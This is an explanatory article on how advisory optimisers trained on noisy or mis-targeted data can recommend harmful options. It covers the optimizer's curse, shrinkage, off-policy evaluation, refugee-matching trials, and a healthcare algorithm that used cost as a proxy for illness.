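# Harmful recommendations from optimisers trained on flawed or biased data

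## How an advisory system turns data into options

Advisory software predicts how well several options would turn out for a person and recommends those with the best predicted outcomes. Doctors use it to choose drugs, investors use it to choose funds, and social-media feeds are a version of it. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of psychological research, distinguishes advisory AI, which gives input to a person who makes the decision, from software that acts on its own.

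An *advisory optimiser* is a system that predicts the value of several options for a user and recommends those with the highest predicted value. Its recommendations can leave the user worse off, even when nobody involved intends this and the user formally makes the choice.

### From records to a recommendation

PETRUSHKA, a web tool for choosing an antidepressant, is a useful example because most of the steps are visible. Its developers started with data on more than 40,000 participants in 130 randomised trials and the health records of over 25 million primary-care patients in England, according to *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*.

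Before a system can turn records into recommendations, developers must pick a *target*, the quantity they train it to predict or raise. If they cannot measure what matters, they use a *proxy*, a measurable substitute. PETRUSHKA has two targets, efficacy and tolerability (HCPLive, *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*). Developers then fit a statistical model that uses facts about a person, such as age, severity of symptoms and earlier treatments, to produce an estimate for each drug. Sorting the estimates gives a ranking, which PETRUSHKA then adjusts to the patient's views on side effects such as sedation or sexual dysfunction.

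In *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression Combining Individual Choices*, the screen shows the patient only the top three drugs in the ranking, with graphics for the strength of each recommendation and the predicted chance of specific adverse effects. These three drugs are the *menu*, the set of options the system shows the user. The patient and clinician discuss the options and choose, and the study's database records their decision. Weeks later, the patient has improved, stopped taking the drug, or done neither. That outcome is a new record, and if developers use it to fit the next version, the sequence starts again with data that the earlier recommendations helped to produce.

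A pipeline of this kind can help patients. In a trial with 520 adults in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant by eight weeks, compared with 27% under usual care, HCPLive reports. Symptoms did not differ significantly at that point, but depression scores were lower in the PETRUSHKA group at 24 weeks. Patients knew which group they were in, and Andrea Cipriani of the University of Oxford, the trial's first author, acknowledged that the design cannot separate the effect of better matching drugs to patients from the effect of asking patients what they want. The trial is therefore evidence for the system as a whole, but provides little evidence about the quality of its predictions.

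### Why a good prediction is not yet a good decision

A recommendation rests on a comparison between two futures, one in which the person takes the action and one in which the person does not. Many deployed systems estimate only one of them. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write the distinction in the notation of causal inference. Let $X$ be what the system has on record about a person, $Y(1)$ the outcome with treatment and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it. A baseline risk score estimates

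$$E[Y(0) \mid X],$$

how the person would fare untreated. The value of treating is the difference

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X].$$

Ranking patients by risk can give the opposite order to ranking them by how much treatment would help. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of relapse untreated and 58% treated, while another has a 30% chance untreated and 10% treated. A risk score ranks the first patient higher, but treatment reduces the second patient's chance of relapse by ten times as many percentage points. Treatment might raise a third patient's chance of relapse from 50% to 55%, and a perfectly accurate risk score would still direct that patient towards it.

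Estimating the difference is hard because each person's record shows only the outcome of the treatment they received. The analyst has to estimate the other outcome from similar people, which works if treated and untreated people are comparable after accounting for $X$. Randomised trials ensure this by design, but ordinary records do not. Liu and colleagues find that developers more often skip this problem and predict $Y$ from all past data, regardless of which treatments people received, so their forecasts implicitly include the effects of past treatment policies.

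In depression care, a forecast can be useful without showing which treatment to choose. Mulsant, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Precision medicine for depression*, analysed 1,307 US veterans who had not responded to treatment after four weeks. The chance of responding by week 12 ranged from about 11% in the least promising group to about 40% in the most promising, and the resulting tool marked 77% of these patients as candidates for a change of treatment. An 11% chance is a good reason to look for another treatment, but it does not establish that any particular alternative would give that patient better odds.

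A single probability is sometimes enough to choose between options. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) studies a clinician who must choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment, where aggressive treatment is typically better if the disease occurs and surveillance is better if it does not. In an invented example, aggressive treatment gains the patient 6 units of health if the disease occurs and loses 2 units to side effects if it does not. With illness probability $p$, the expected gain is $6p - 2(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ exceeds 0.25. The clinician can decide from $p$ alone only because the 6 and the 2 are already known.

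Even then, $p$ is an estimate. Medical research often proposes acting as if the estimate were correct, which the same paper calls plug-in prediction. If the model gives 0.30 and the truth is 0.20, the clinician treats, expecting to gain 0.4 units, and on average loses 0.4. Estimating 0.90 when the truth is 0.80 is an error of the same size, but it doesn't change the decision, since treatment is right at both values. A model's overall accuracy is therefore a weak guide to the decisions it will produce. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises clinical researchers because they tend to treat prediction as an end in itself and seldom judge a method by the treatment choices that follow from it.

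Risk scores can still be useful. Liu and colleagues note that putting the neediest first may match what people think is fair, even where others would benefit more. How much benefit this loses depends on how closely risk correlates with benefit, and someone has to check that for each programme.

### The case against "predictive optimization"

The gap between prediction and decision heads a longer list of objections. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, coined the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then use the prediction to decide something about that individual. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, compiled 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including tools for pretrial detention, hiring and lending. Seven shortcomings recur:

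- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student with a high predicted risk of dropping out may simply be moving to another city, and extra tutoring will not change that.
- The target differs from what the developers care about. Courts want to know about future crime, and the data contain arrests.
- The training data come from a different setting. In some jurisdictions that use one pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so the tool's thresholds lead to too much detention.
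- Individual futures are hard to predict at all. The company Epic claimed that its sepsis model would rank a random patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time; a later outside study put the figure at 63%, where guessing gives 50%.
- Error rates differ between groups. If an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a score whose percentages are right for both will generally not give both the same rate of false alarms.
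- People cannot effectively contest the result, and the explanations and appeals that would let them do so eat up the promised savings.
- People adapt to the measure. A proposed score for allocating kidneys by years of life gained would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed young.

The sharpest disagreement is over how often prediction is enough. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Their main medical case was hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who dies within a year of surgery. Wang and colleagues reply that surviving patients also differ in complications, recovery time and how much risk they would accept. They add that, on Kleinberg's own figures, reallocating the riskiest 10% of operations would avert 10,512 futile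 ones but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation averted. The proposal could still be worthwhile, since the freed operations would go to other patients who need them, but that depends on how much each group gains from surgery, which a mortality forecast does not measure.

Many of the 56 pairings of a system with one of the seven shortcomings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to companies' secrecy. Their February 2023 draft called the whole category of systems presumptively illegitimate, but the abstract of the version published in 2024 makes the milder claim that such systems fail on their own terms.

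The critique is aimed at institutions that decide about people, and it accepts that a decision-maker needs closer scrutiny when the individual has less choice. A wrong target or an unrepresentative data set distorts an optimiser's ranking in the same way whoever makes the final decision. An advisory optimiser may seem milder because the user can refuse its recommendations, but whether the user can correct for the distortion is a separate question. Answering it requires a definition of what there is to avoid.

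### What counts as harm

The *outside option* is what the user would have done without the recommendation, which may be nothing. *Harm* is an outcome worse for the user than the outside option would have produced.

Take a service that scores four treatments for one patient, on a scale where doing nothing is worth 0. Treatment $i$ would in fact change the patient's health by $v_i$. The service has only an estimate, $x_i = v_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is random error. The numbers are invented:

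| Treatment | True value | Error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| C | −1 | +4 | +3 |
| D | −3 | +1 | −2 |

The patient sees only the estimates, and a three-option menu lists B, C and A in that order. A patient who takes B gains 1 after a forecast of 4. This is disappointment, a benefit smaller than promised, which one should expect from options at the top of a noisy ranking (decision analysts call this tendency the optimizer's curse). B still beats doing nothing, so the patient is not harmed, even though A would have been better by 3. A patient who takes C is harmed, ending up 1 below where doing nothing would have left them.

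If the service brings younger patients an average gain of 4 and older patients an average gain of 1 compared with doing nothing, the gap may well be unjust, but neither group is worse off on average. The unequal benefit becomes harm if the service replaces something that served the older patients better.

The outside option is often not zero. In the PETRUSHKA trial, the alternative was usual care, and a doctor without the tool would still have prescribed something. If that prescription were worth 3, B would harm the patient by 2, even though it is better than no treatment. A recommendation can therefore harm a patient who has a good doctor even if it would help someone with no other source of care.

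Harm in this sense also cannot be seen in any single record. A patient who takes C and slowly gets better cannot learn that doing nothing would have been even better. Trials can compare groups, but even when a group gains on average, some people in it may end up worse off.

Suppose the menu instead lists only C and another treatment with a true value of −2 and an estimate of +3, and omits "no treatment". The patient still picks, and may deliberate carefully, but both options do harm and look beneficial. This is a *nominal choice*, which the user formally makes but which gives them little real power to avoid harm, given the menu and the information supplied. PETRUSHKA's design is fairly different, because patients see predicted side effects and have a clinician in the room.

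### Feeds, financial advisers and chatbots

The feed on the social network X follows the same sequence closely. According to xAI's *x algorithm*, the published description of the code, a model predicts the probability that the user will engage with each post in various ways, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that Twitter's earlier formula was essentially the same. It multiplied each probability by a weight, added the results, and placed posts with higher totals higher in the feed. The target is engagement, the menu is whatever reaches the screen, and the outside option might be another post, a book or sleep. The feed differs from ordinary advice in that nobody asked for it and a single post seldom matters much, so any harm has to build up over many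 small choices.

An automated financial adviser fits this description more closely. The options are portfolios, the target might be forecast return adjusted for risk, and the outside option might be a savings account. Because that account pays interest, an investment can grow and still leave the client worse off than the outside option. A bad forecast can also take years to become apparent.

Chatbots fit least well. A chatbot generates its options as it writes, and it seldom gives each one an explicit score. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, locates the optimising in the training instead. In his simplified account, engineers train the model to imitate human text and then adjust it to maximise

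$$E[S(A,Q)] - \lambda\, d(\pi, \hat{\pi}),$$

where $S$ is the user's satisfaction with answer $A$ to question $Q$, and the second term is a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving the model $\pi$ too far from the imitating model $\hat{\pi}$. The patient's health appears nowhere in the formula. If the people whose preferences shaped the training favoured diet and exercise, the chatbot will tend to favour them over statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), although the odds that either will work for a given patient stay what they were. Weisenthal grants that a chatbot can look up a guideline and give a sensible answer. Its menu is then the handful of options that the answer mentions, and the user has no list of scores to inspect.

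In all of these systems, four sources of error can make a harmful option rank higher: noise in the estimates, a target that differs from what is good for the user, records that misrepresent what happened to people, and earlier recommendations that affect later training data.

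## Why the best-looking option is often worse than it looks

Random error can make a harmful option rank first, even when the target is right, the records are accurate and every estimate is correct on average. An option may rank first because it is good or because the error in its estimate happened to be favourable, and the estimate does not show how much each contributed.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the recommended option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that each option's errors would average zero over many repetitions of the analysis.

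### Why the winner's error is positive on average

The proof takes a few lines, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. As before, option $i$ has true value $v_i$, and the system has only the estimate $x_i = v_i + e_i$. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then $x_w \ge x_j$, because $w$ came top of the ranking, and $v_w \le v_j$, because no option is better than $j$. It follows that

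$$x_w - v_w \;\ge\; x_j - v_j.$$

The left side is the winner's error and the right side is the error of the truly best option. Which option is truly best does not depend on the data, so its error averages zero, and therefore

$$E[e_w] \ge 0.$$

The winning option's estimated value is too high on average whenever noise sometimes lifts another option past the best one. This happens even though each option's own error averages zero, because the winner is chosen using the same noisy estimates.

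Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has three options that are all truly worth 0, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who takes the top option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With two options the figure is 0.56, with five it is 1.16 and with ten it is 1.54. The expected disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. If a service's estimates have a standard deviation of 4 points on some health scale, the highest of its estimates for three equally good treatments will be about 3.4 points too high on average.

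Expected disappointment is greatest when the options are identical. When their true values are further apart, the truly best option ranks first more often, and its error averages zero. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$, again with errors of standard deviation 1. When $\Delta$ is 1.0, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option ranks first 73% of the time. When $\Delta$ is 2.0, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave the disappointment for $\Delta = 1.0$ as only 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, and the old numbers still appear in teaching material, including Ben-Haim's notes.

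How far the chosen option falls short of its estimate also depends on whether the errors are correlated. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, it is too high only half the time, and the chosen option is on average as good as estimated. A system that overestimates how ill a patient is may overestimate every drug's benefit by a similar amount. The ranking of the drugs then stays the same, but every drug looks better than it should compared with taking no drug.

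### When disappointment becomes harm

As treatment B showed earlier, a patient can gain less than forecast without being harmed. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the optimiser is not making bad decisions and that only the forecast of their value is too optimistic. That is right if the estimates are equally noisy and the user has to take one of the options. But an advisory optimiser usually also has to determine whether any option beats the outside option, and an inflated estimate can change the answer.

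Suppose every treatment on offer is truly worth −0.5, so that all of them do harm, and the system recommends the top treatment whenever its estimate is above 0. A single estimate stays below 0 with probability $\Phi(0.5/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $n$ independent estimates, the chance that at least one harmful treatment looks helpful is

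$$1 - \Phi(0.5/\sigma)^n.$$

The error depends on how many records the system has. If each estimate is the average change in $m$ patients, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 5, then $\sigma = 5/\sqrt{m}$. For this invented case, the chances are:

| Records per treatment | Standard deviation of error | One treatment | Three treatments | Ten treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 31% | 67% | 97.5% |
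| 100 | 0.5 | 16% | 40% | 82% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 2% | 7% | 21% |

Groups with few records therefore face more harmful recommendations, even if the system uses the same formula for everyone and every record is accurate. Patients with a rare condition, or from a community that seldom appears in the data, might be in the top row while most patients are in the bottom one. The system also makes one estimate of each treatment for the whole group, so an unlucky error leads it to give every member the same harmful recommendation until new data correct the estimate.

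A longer list of candidates makes a harmful recommendation more likely here. With 100 records per treatment, going from three candidates to ten raises the chance from 40% to 82%. In practice, some of the extra candidates might be good, and then the longer list can be worth having.

Some estimates can also be noisier than others. Suppose a well-studied treatment has a true value of +1 and an estimate with an error of 0.2, while a little-studied treatment has a true value of −1 and an estimate with an error of 2. The harmful treatment will have the higher estimate about 16% of the time. With five such little-studied treatments, at least one will outrank the good treatment about 58% of the time. Ranking by raw estimates tends to favour the options developers know least about, and in this case it can lead them to choose a harmful treatment as well as overestimate its value.

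### Shrinkage, and the prior it depends on

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with what they call "disciplined skepticism". The system starts from a *prior*, a statement of what options of this kind are usually worth, and pulls each estimate towards it. If true values vary around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and estimate $i$ has an error of standard deviation $s_i$, then with normal distributions the adjusted estimate is

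$$\hat v_i = b_i x_i + (1 - b_i)\,m, \qquad b_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}.$$

This correction is called shrinkage. *SAGE* (2026) applies it to the measured gains of a method for improving chatbot prompts, and explains that a precise estimate keeps almost all of its value while a very noisy one moves almost all the way back to the mean. The correction removes the curse because $\hat v_i$ is the average true value of all the options that would have produced the same data. Picking the option with the highest adjusted estimate therefore leads to no disappointment on average, provided that the prior is right.

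Shrinkage can also change how the treatments rank. If $m = 0$ and $\tau = 1$ in the example with unequal noise, the well-studied treatment has $b = 0.96$, so an estimate of +1 becomes 0.96. A little-studied one has $b = 0.2$, so an estimate of +3 becomes 0.6 and drops to second place. The chance that any of the five harmful treatments ranks first falls from 58% to about 2%.

Shrinking an estimate towards 0 cannot make a harmful treatment that looks beneficial look harmful. When $m = 0$, the adjusted estimate is $b_i x_i$, which has the same sign as $x_i$ because $b_i$ is positive. If three treatments are each worth −0.5 and the errors have standard deviation 1, shrinkage lowers the estimated benefit shown to the patient, but the same harmful treatment is recommended and the chance of a harmful recommendation stays at 67%.

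The adjustment stops the recommendation only if the prior mean is right. With $m = -0.5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, $b$ is 0.2, and a raw estimate has to exceed +2 before the adjusted one is positive. Three treatments that are all worth −0.5 produce such an estimate only about 2% of the time. But if the scepticism is misplaced and a treatment is truly worth +1, its estimate would exceed +2 only 16% of the time.

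Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these probability distributions. He prefers rules that aim for an acceptable result under the widest range of errors, one of several cautious ways to select options. A common way to get the distributions is *empirical Bayes*, which fits the prior to the estimates for many options together. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it at Meta, where the experiments that managers select for launch tend to have inflated results. The method adds a shrinkage factor specific to each experiment, so that a wrong prior does less damage, and the paper reports less bias than existing methods in simulations and on Meta's data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the right correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the value of the selected option or to limit regret about the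 selection.

For a small group, a prior fitted mostly to other people can do more damage than no prior. Suppose a treatment helps most patients, so developers fit a prior with mean +2 and $\tau = 1$, but its true effect on a group with few records is −0.5. The group's own estimate has a standard error of 1, so $b$ is 0.5 and the adjusted estimate is $0.5x + 1$. The treatment therefore looks helpful whenever the raw estimate is above −2, which happens 93% of the time. Without shrinkage, it would look helpful 31% of the time. The developers could fit a separate prior for the group, but this is hardest to do when the group has few records.

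### Judging a system by its own predictions

Whether or not developers shrink the estimates, they still need to know whether people would do better if they followed the recommendations. In this literature, a *policy* is a rule that assigns an option to each person. *Model-based evaluation* averages the model's predicted outcomes for the options that the policy would give the people in the records. It takes little effort and can be used on any policy, but the policy selected those options because their predictions were high, so the optimizer's curse applies to the evaluation too.

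*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) looked for this method in ten years of the journal *Management Science*. (The winner's curse is a closely related idea from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize.) It found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 (96%) evaluated the decision with model predictions, and 35 of those used exactly the same model that had chosen it. Sixteen of the 53 were about health care. Only nine reported a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of the intervals allowed for the optimisation. The survey covers one journal, and a language model did the first round of screening, so the 96% is not an estimate for research in general.

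Choosing a policy with one half of the records and evaluating it with the other works well for some advisers, but fresh data doesn't always solve the problem. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, treat the optimiser's curse as a relative of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data. In their example, which selects a 40-dimensional portfolio using 100 observations, the naive estimate of the portfolio's risk is too low. Repeatedly holding out a fifth of the data gives an estimate that is too high, because each trial portfolio is based on less data. Their analytical correction comes close to the true risk. Held-out data can be used to evaluate any portfolio because the market records the return on every asset, whether or not the investor held it. But a medical record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received,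 so someone has to estimate the outcomes of the alternatives with a model.

If that model is wrong in a consistent way, fresh data will reproduce the mistake. Bastani and colleagues show this with a single treatment whose dose $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The benefit rises in a straight line to a maximum of 1 at a dose of 0.9, and then falls steeply to 0 at a dose of 1. Past patients received doses uniformly at random, there is no noise, and there are infinitely many records. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, $\hat f(t) = \beta t$. With $f$ as the true curve, least squares gives

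$$\beta = \frac{E[t f(t)]}{E[t^2]} = \frac{1.9/6}{1/3} = 0.95.$$

The line keeps rising, so the system recommends the maximum dose. It predicts a benefit of 0.95, but the actual benefit at that dose is 0. Patients who received random doses gained 0.5 on average, so replacing a random dose with the recommended one harms patients on average.

The model's mean squared error, the average of its squared prediction errors, is 0.0325. This isn't an especially good fit, since the outcomes have a variance of 0.083. The example is more worrying if the peak moves to 0.99. The error then falls to about 0.0033 and the line accounts for 96% of the variation, but the predicted outcome at the chosen dose is 0.995 and the actual outcome is still 0. The model is accurate for nearly all doses, but the optimiser selects the one where it is most wrong. A second sample would give the same line, so neither sample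 splitting nor a check of the model's stability would reveal the problem.

Flexible models avoid the straight-line mistake, but with limited data they need *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps a model simple unless the data strongly support something more complicated. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which this penalty creates a false gain. Two cities are equally good for everyone, and a refugee's job prospects depend only on a personal trait, with strength $b$ (a different quantity from the shrinkage factor). Nearly all past refugees went to city B, so the data can't show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B, and the penalty leads the model to attribute half the effect to each explanation. The model then implies that people with low values of the trait would do better in city A, and it predicts an average gain of about $0.2b$ from sending them there, when the true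 gain is 0. This happens even though past placements were random and the method could have fitted the correct model.

### Refugee matching in a world where it cannot work

Refugee matching is the most thoroughly argued example. An algorithm predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each possible location, then recommends the placements that maximise total predicted employment without exceeding any location's capacity. The Immigration Policy Lab (2019) developed the algorithm and used the records of a large US resettlement agency to train and test it. The training data covered more than 30,000 working-age refugees. According to the lab, the median refugee would have been more than twice as likely to find a job if the algorithm had chosen the location.

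Bastani and colleagues built a simulated version with 43 locations, 33,000 refugees in the training data and 1,000 to place. They set each refugee's chance of employment to the average of a personal component and a location component, so a better location helped every refugee equally. Because every location was filled, moving people around could change who was likely to find work but not the expected number who did, and the true gain from any matching policy was zero.

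With the type of model used in the original work, model-based evaluation showed a false gain in employment of around 60%. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains in this set-up but larger ones in others. Retraining the models on resampled data, a common check, reduced the original type's false gain but left it large.

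This simulation shows that the method can produce a large estimated gain when there is none, but, as Bastani and colleagues say, it does not show that the gains estimated from real data were false. Matching relies on some people doing better in some places, for example because they already speak the local language, and the simulation deliberately removed those differences.

### Evaluation without the model

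*Model-free evaluation* leaves the predictions out. Its standard form, inverse probability weighting, uses only people who happened to receive the option that the new policy would have given them. Let $A_i$ be the option person $i$ received, $g_i$ the option that the policy recommends, $Y_i$ the outcome, and $\pi_i$ the probability with which person $i$ would have received the option they got. For $N$ people, the estimate of the policy's value is

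$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,A_i = g_i} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Someone who had a 1-in-43 chance of ending up in the recommended city counts 43 times if they did and not at all otherwise. On average each person counts once, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model behind the policy is. In the dose example, the analyst would look at patients who actually received close to the maximum dose. Those with doses above 0.99 gained an average of 0.05, so the analyst would see that the predicted 0.95 was far too high.

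The method works only if the analyst knows the probabilities or can estimate them, every recommended option had some chance of being used, and the policy comes from separate data. It fails if there is confounding, meaning that a hidden common cause affects both treatment and outcome.

The main drawback of weighting is its high variance. If 1,000 refugees each had an equal chance of going to any of 43 locations, only about 23 would have gone where the policy recommends, and the estimate would depend entirely on their outcomes. With an employment rate of 34%, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points. A more elaborate form, augmented weighting, starts from the model's predictions and uses the matching cases to correct them. It remains unbiased if the assignment probabilities are right, and it is more precise when the model is good.

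Bastani and colleagues call the most dangerous situation "medium data". There are enough records to train a model that passes the usual accuracy checks, but too few to make the weighted estimate precise. The model's estimate is precise but may be badly inflated, and the weighted estimate, which avoids that inflation, is too uncertain to reveal it.

### What the refugee data and a field trial show

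*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) responds to Bastani and colleagues' critique by applying model-free methods to the real US records. In the original data, 33.7% of refugees had found work, and the model-based estimate of the gain was 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave an estimate of 14.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 28.8), and augmented weighting gave 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6). Across ten variants with different data and assumptions, the inverse probability weighting estimate ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and four of the ten intervals included zero.

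The reply concludes that the winner's curse did not drive the original results, but the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Every estimate is positive, which makes a true gain of zero fairly unlikely. However, the intervals are wide enough to allow a gain half as large as originally promised, and the ten variants reuse overlapping records, so they are not ten separate confirmations. The two teams also disagree about regularisation. Bansak and colleagues suggest that it flattened their models' predictions, making them too low for the best matches. In the two-city example, it has the opposite effect. Both can happen, and the estimates are too imprecise to show which effect was larger in the US data.

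A randomised trial avoids the problem because it observes the outcomes of people who received the recommendations. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such trial for refugee matching. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly assigned about 2,000 refugee cases (individuals or families) to receive either the algorithm's recommended canton or one drawn at random. Placement officers made the final decision, and neither they nor the refugees knew where a recommendation had come from. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton, so the algorithm could not succeed just by sending more people to places with more jobs.

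Over three years, adults in the comparison group were employed for 22.3% of months. The algorithm's recommendations added 2.2 percentage points on average, a small benefit with a confidence interval (0.05 to 4.33) that only just excludes zero. The researchers who ran the trial had also developed the tool.

An earlier test on past Swiss records had predicted that matching would raise employment in the third year from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 points. In the closest comparison from the trial, the gain was 4.6 points. The optimizer's curse can't be blamed for the whole shortfall, because the trial's algorithm worked under nationality quotas that the earlier test had ignored, had to place people one at a time as they arrived, and used fewer facts about each person. Predictions were more accurate for the policy that the authority deployed. Among people placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted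 a gain of 3.0 points and the trial measured 3.9.

People placed in 2020 and 2021 showed no detectable benefit, although the model predicted one for them too. The model had learned from labour-market records from before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, officers could learn almost nothing from its rankings about which of the top-ranked cantons would be better for a given person. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this failure arose because the old records were a poor guide to the new conditions, so no correction for noise would have caught it. The comparison between periods was not part of the trial's registered plan, so it is more tentative than the overall result.

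Among the 2022 and 2023 arrivals, 34.4% of cases in the algorithm's group had no employment in three years, compared with 39.0% in the other group. As in any trial, some individuals may have lost out. The trial also counted months in work, which the authority had told the algorithm to maximise, and the register it used contains no wage data.

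## When the system is trained towards the wrong target

The Swiss refugee algorithm's target is months in work, which counts a badly paid job as much as a well paid one. More data and careful shrinkage would improve its predictions of employment without making employment a better measure of how well a refugee is doing. Even a model that predicts its target accurately can make harmful recommendations if its developers chose the wrong target.

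### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing, appointments and coordination to patients with complex illnesses. Places are scarce, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. By industry estimates at the time, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. The tool in the study ranked patients for a programme, but a system that ranks treatments for a patient can fail in the same way.

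The hospital in the study automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked primary-care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The score was meant to identify need, but it was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. This target seemed reasonable because insurance claims record spending precisely, sicker people usually cost more, and one aim of the programme is to save money.

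Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The scores predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were \$35,541 and \$34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

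A simple model shows how equal cost can hide unequal illness. Let $H$ be how ill a person is, $C$ what their care costs, and $s_g$ what the health system spends per unit of illness in group $g$. Then

$$C = s_g H, \qquad \text{so} \qquad H = \frac{C}{s_g}.$$

Two people with the same score have the same predicted cost. If spending per unit of illness is 21% lower in one group, its members are $1/0.79 \approx 1.26$ times as ill at any given score, which is the ratio of 4.8 to 3.8. Real spending is not exactly proportional to illness, but the records do show the kind of spending gap this model assumes. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year.

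Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance does not explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. The software did not use race as an input, so deleting race from the data could not have solved the problem. A more accurate model of spending would not have solved it either, because it would have reproduced the low spending on Black patients more closely.

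### What changing the target achieved

The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, with the same method and inputs, and changed only the target. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. For each model, the table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile:

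| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which then accounted for somewhat less of the spending and more of the illness. The study's better-known figure, a rise in that share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the selection threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulated rise shows the size of the gap, and no retrained model achieved it.

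Doctors used judgement about patients between the two thresholds but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and selecting the people with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they planned to include such changes in a future version. The result came from past data and doesn't show what happened to patients afterwards.

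The case has become a standard example of *label bias*, the use of a distorted target in training. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool its developers tested on the same choice of target, costs or chronic conditions. They used a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to detect the distorted target and select a better one, so a hospital could run a check of this size before training a full model.

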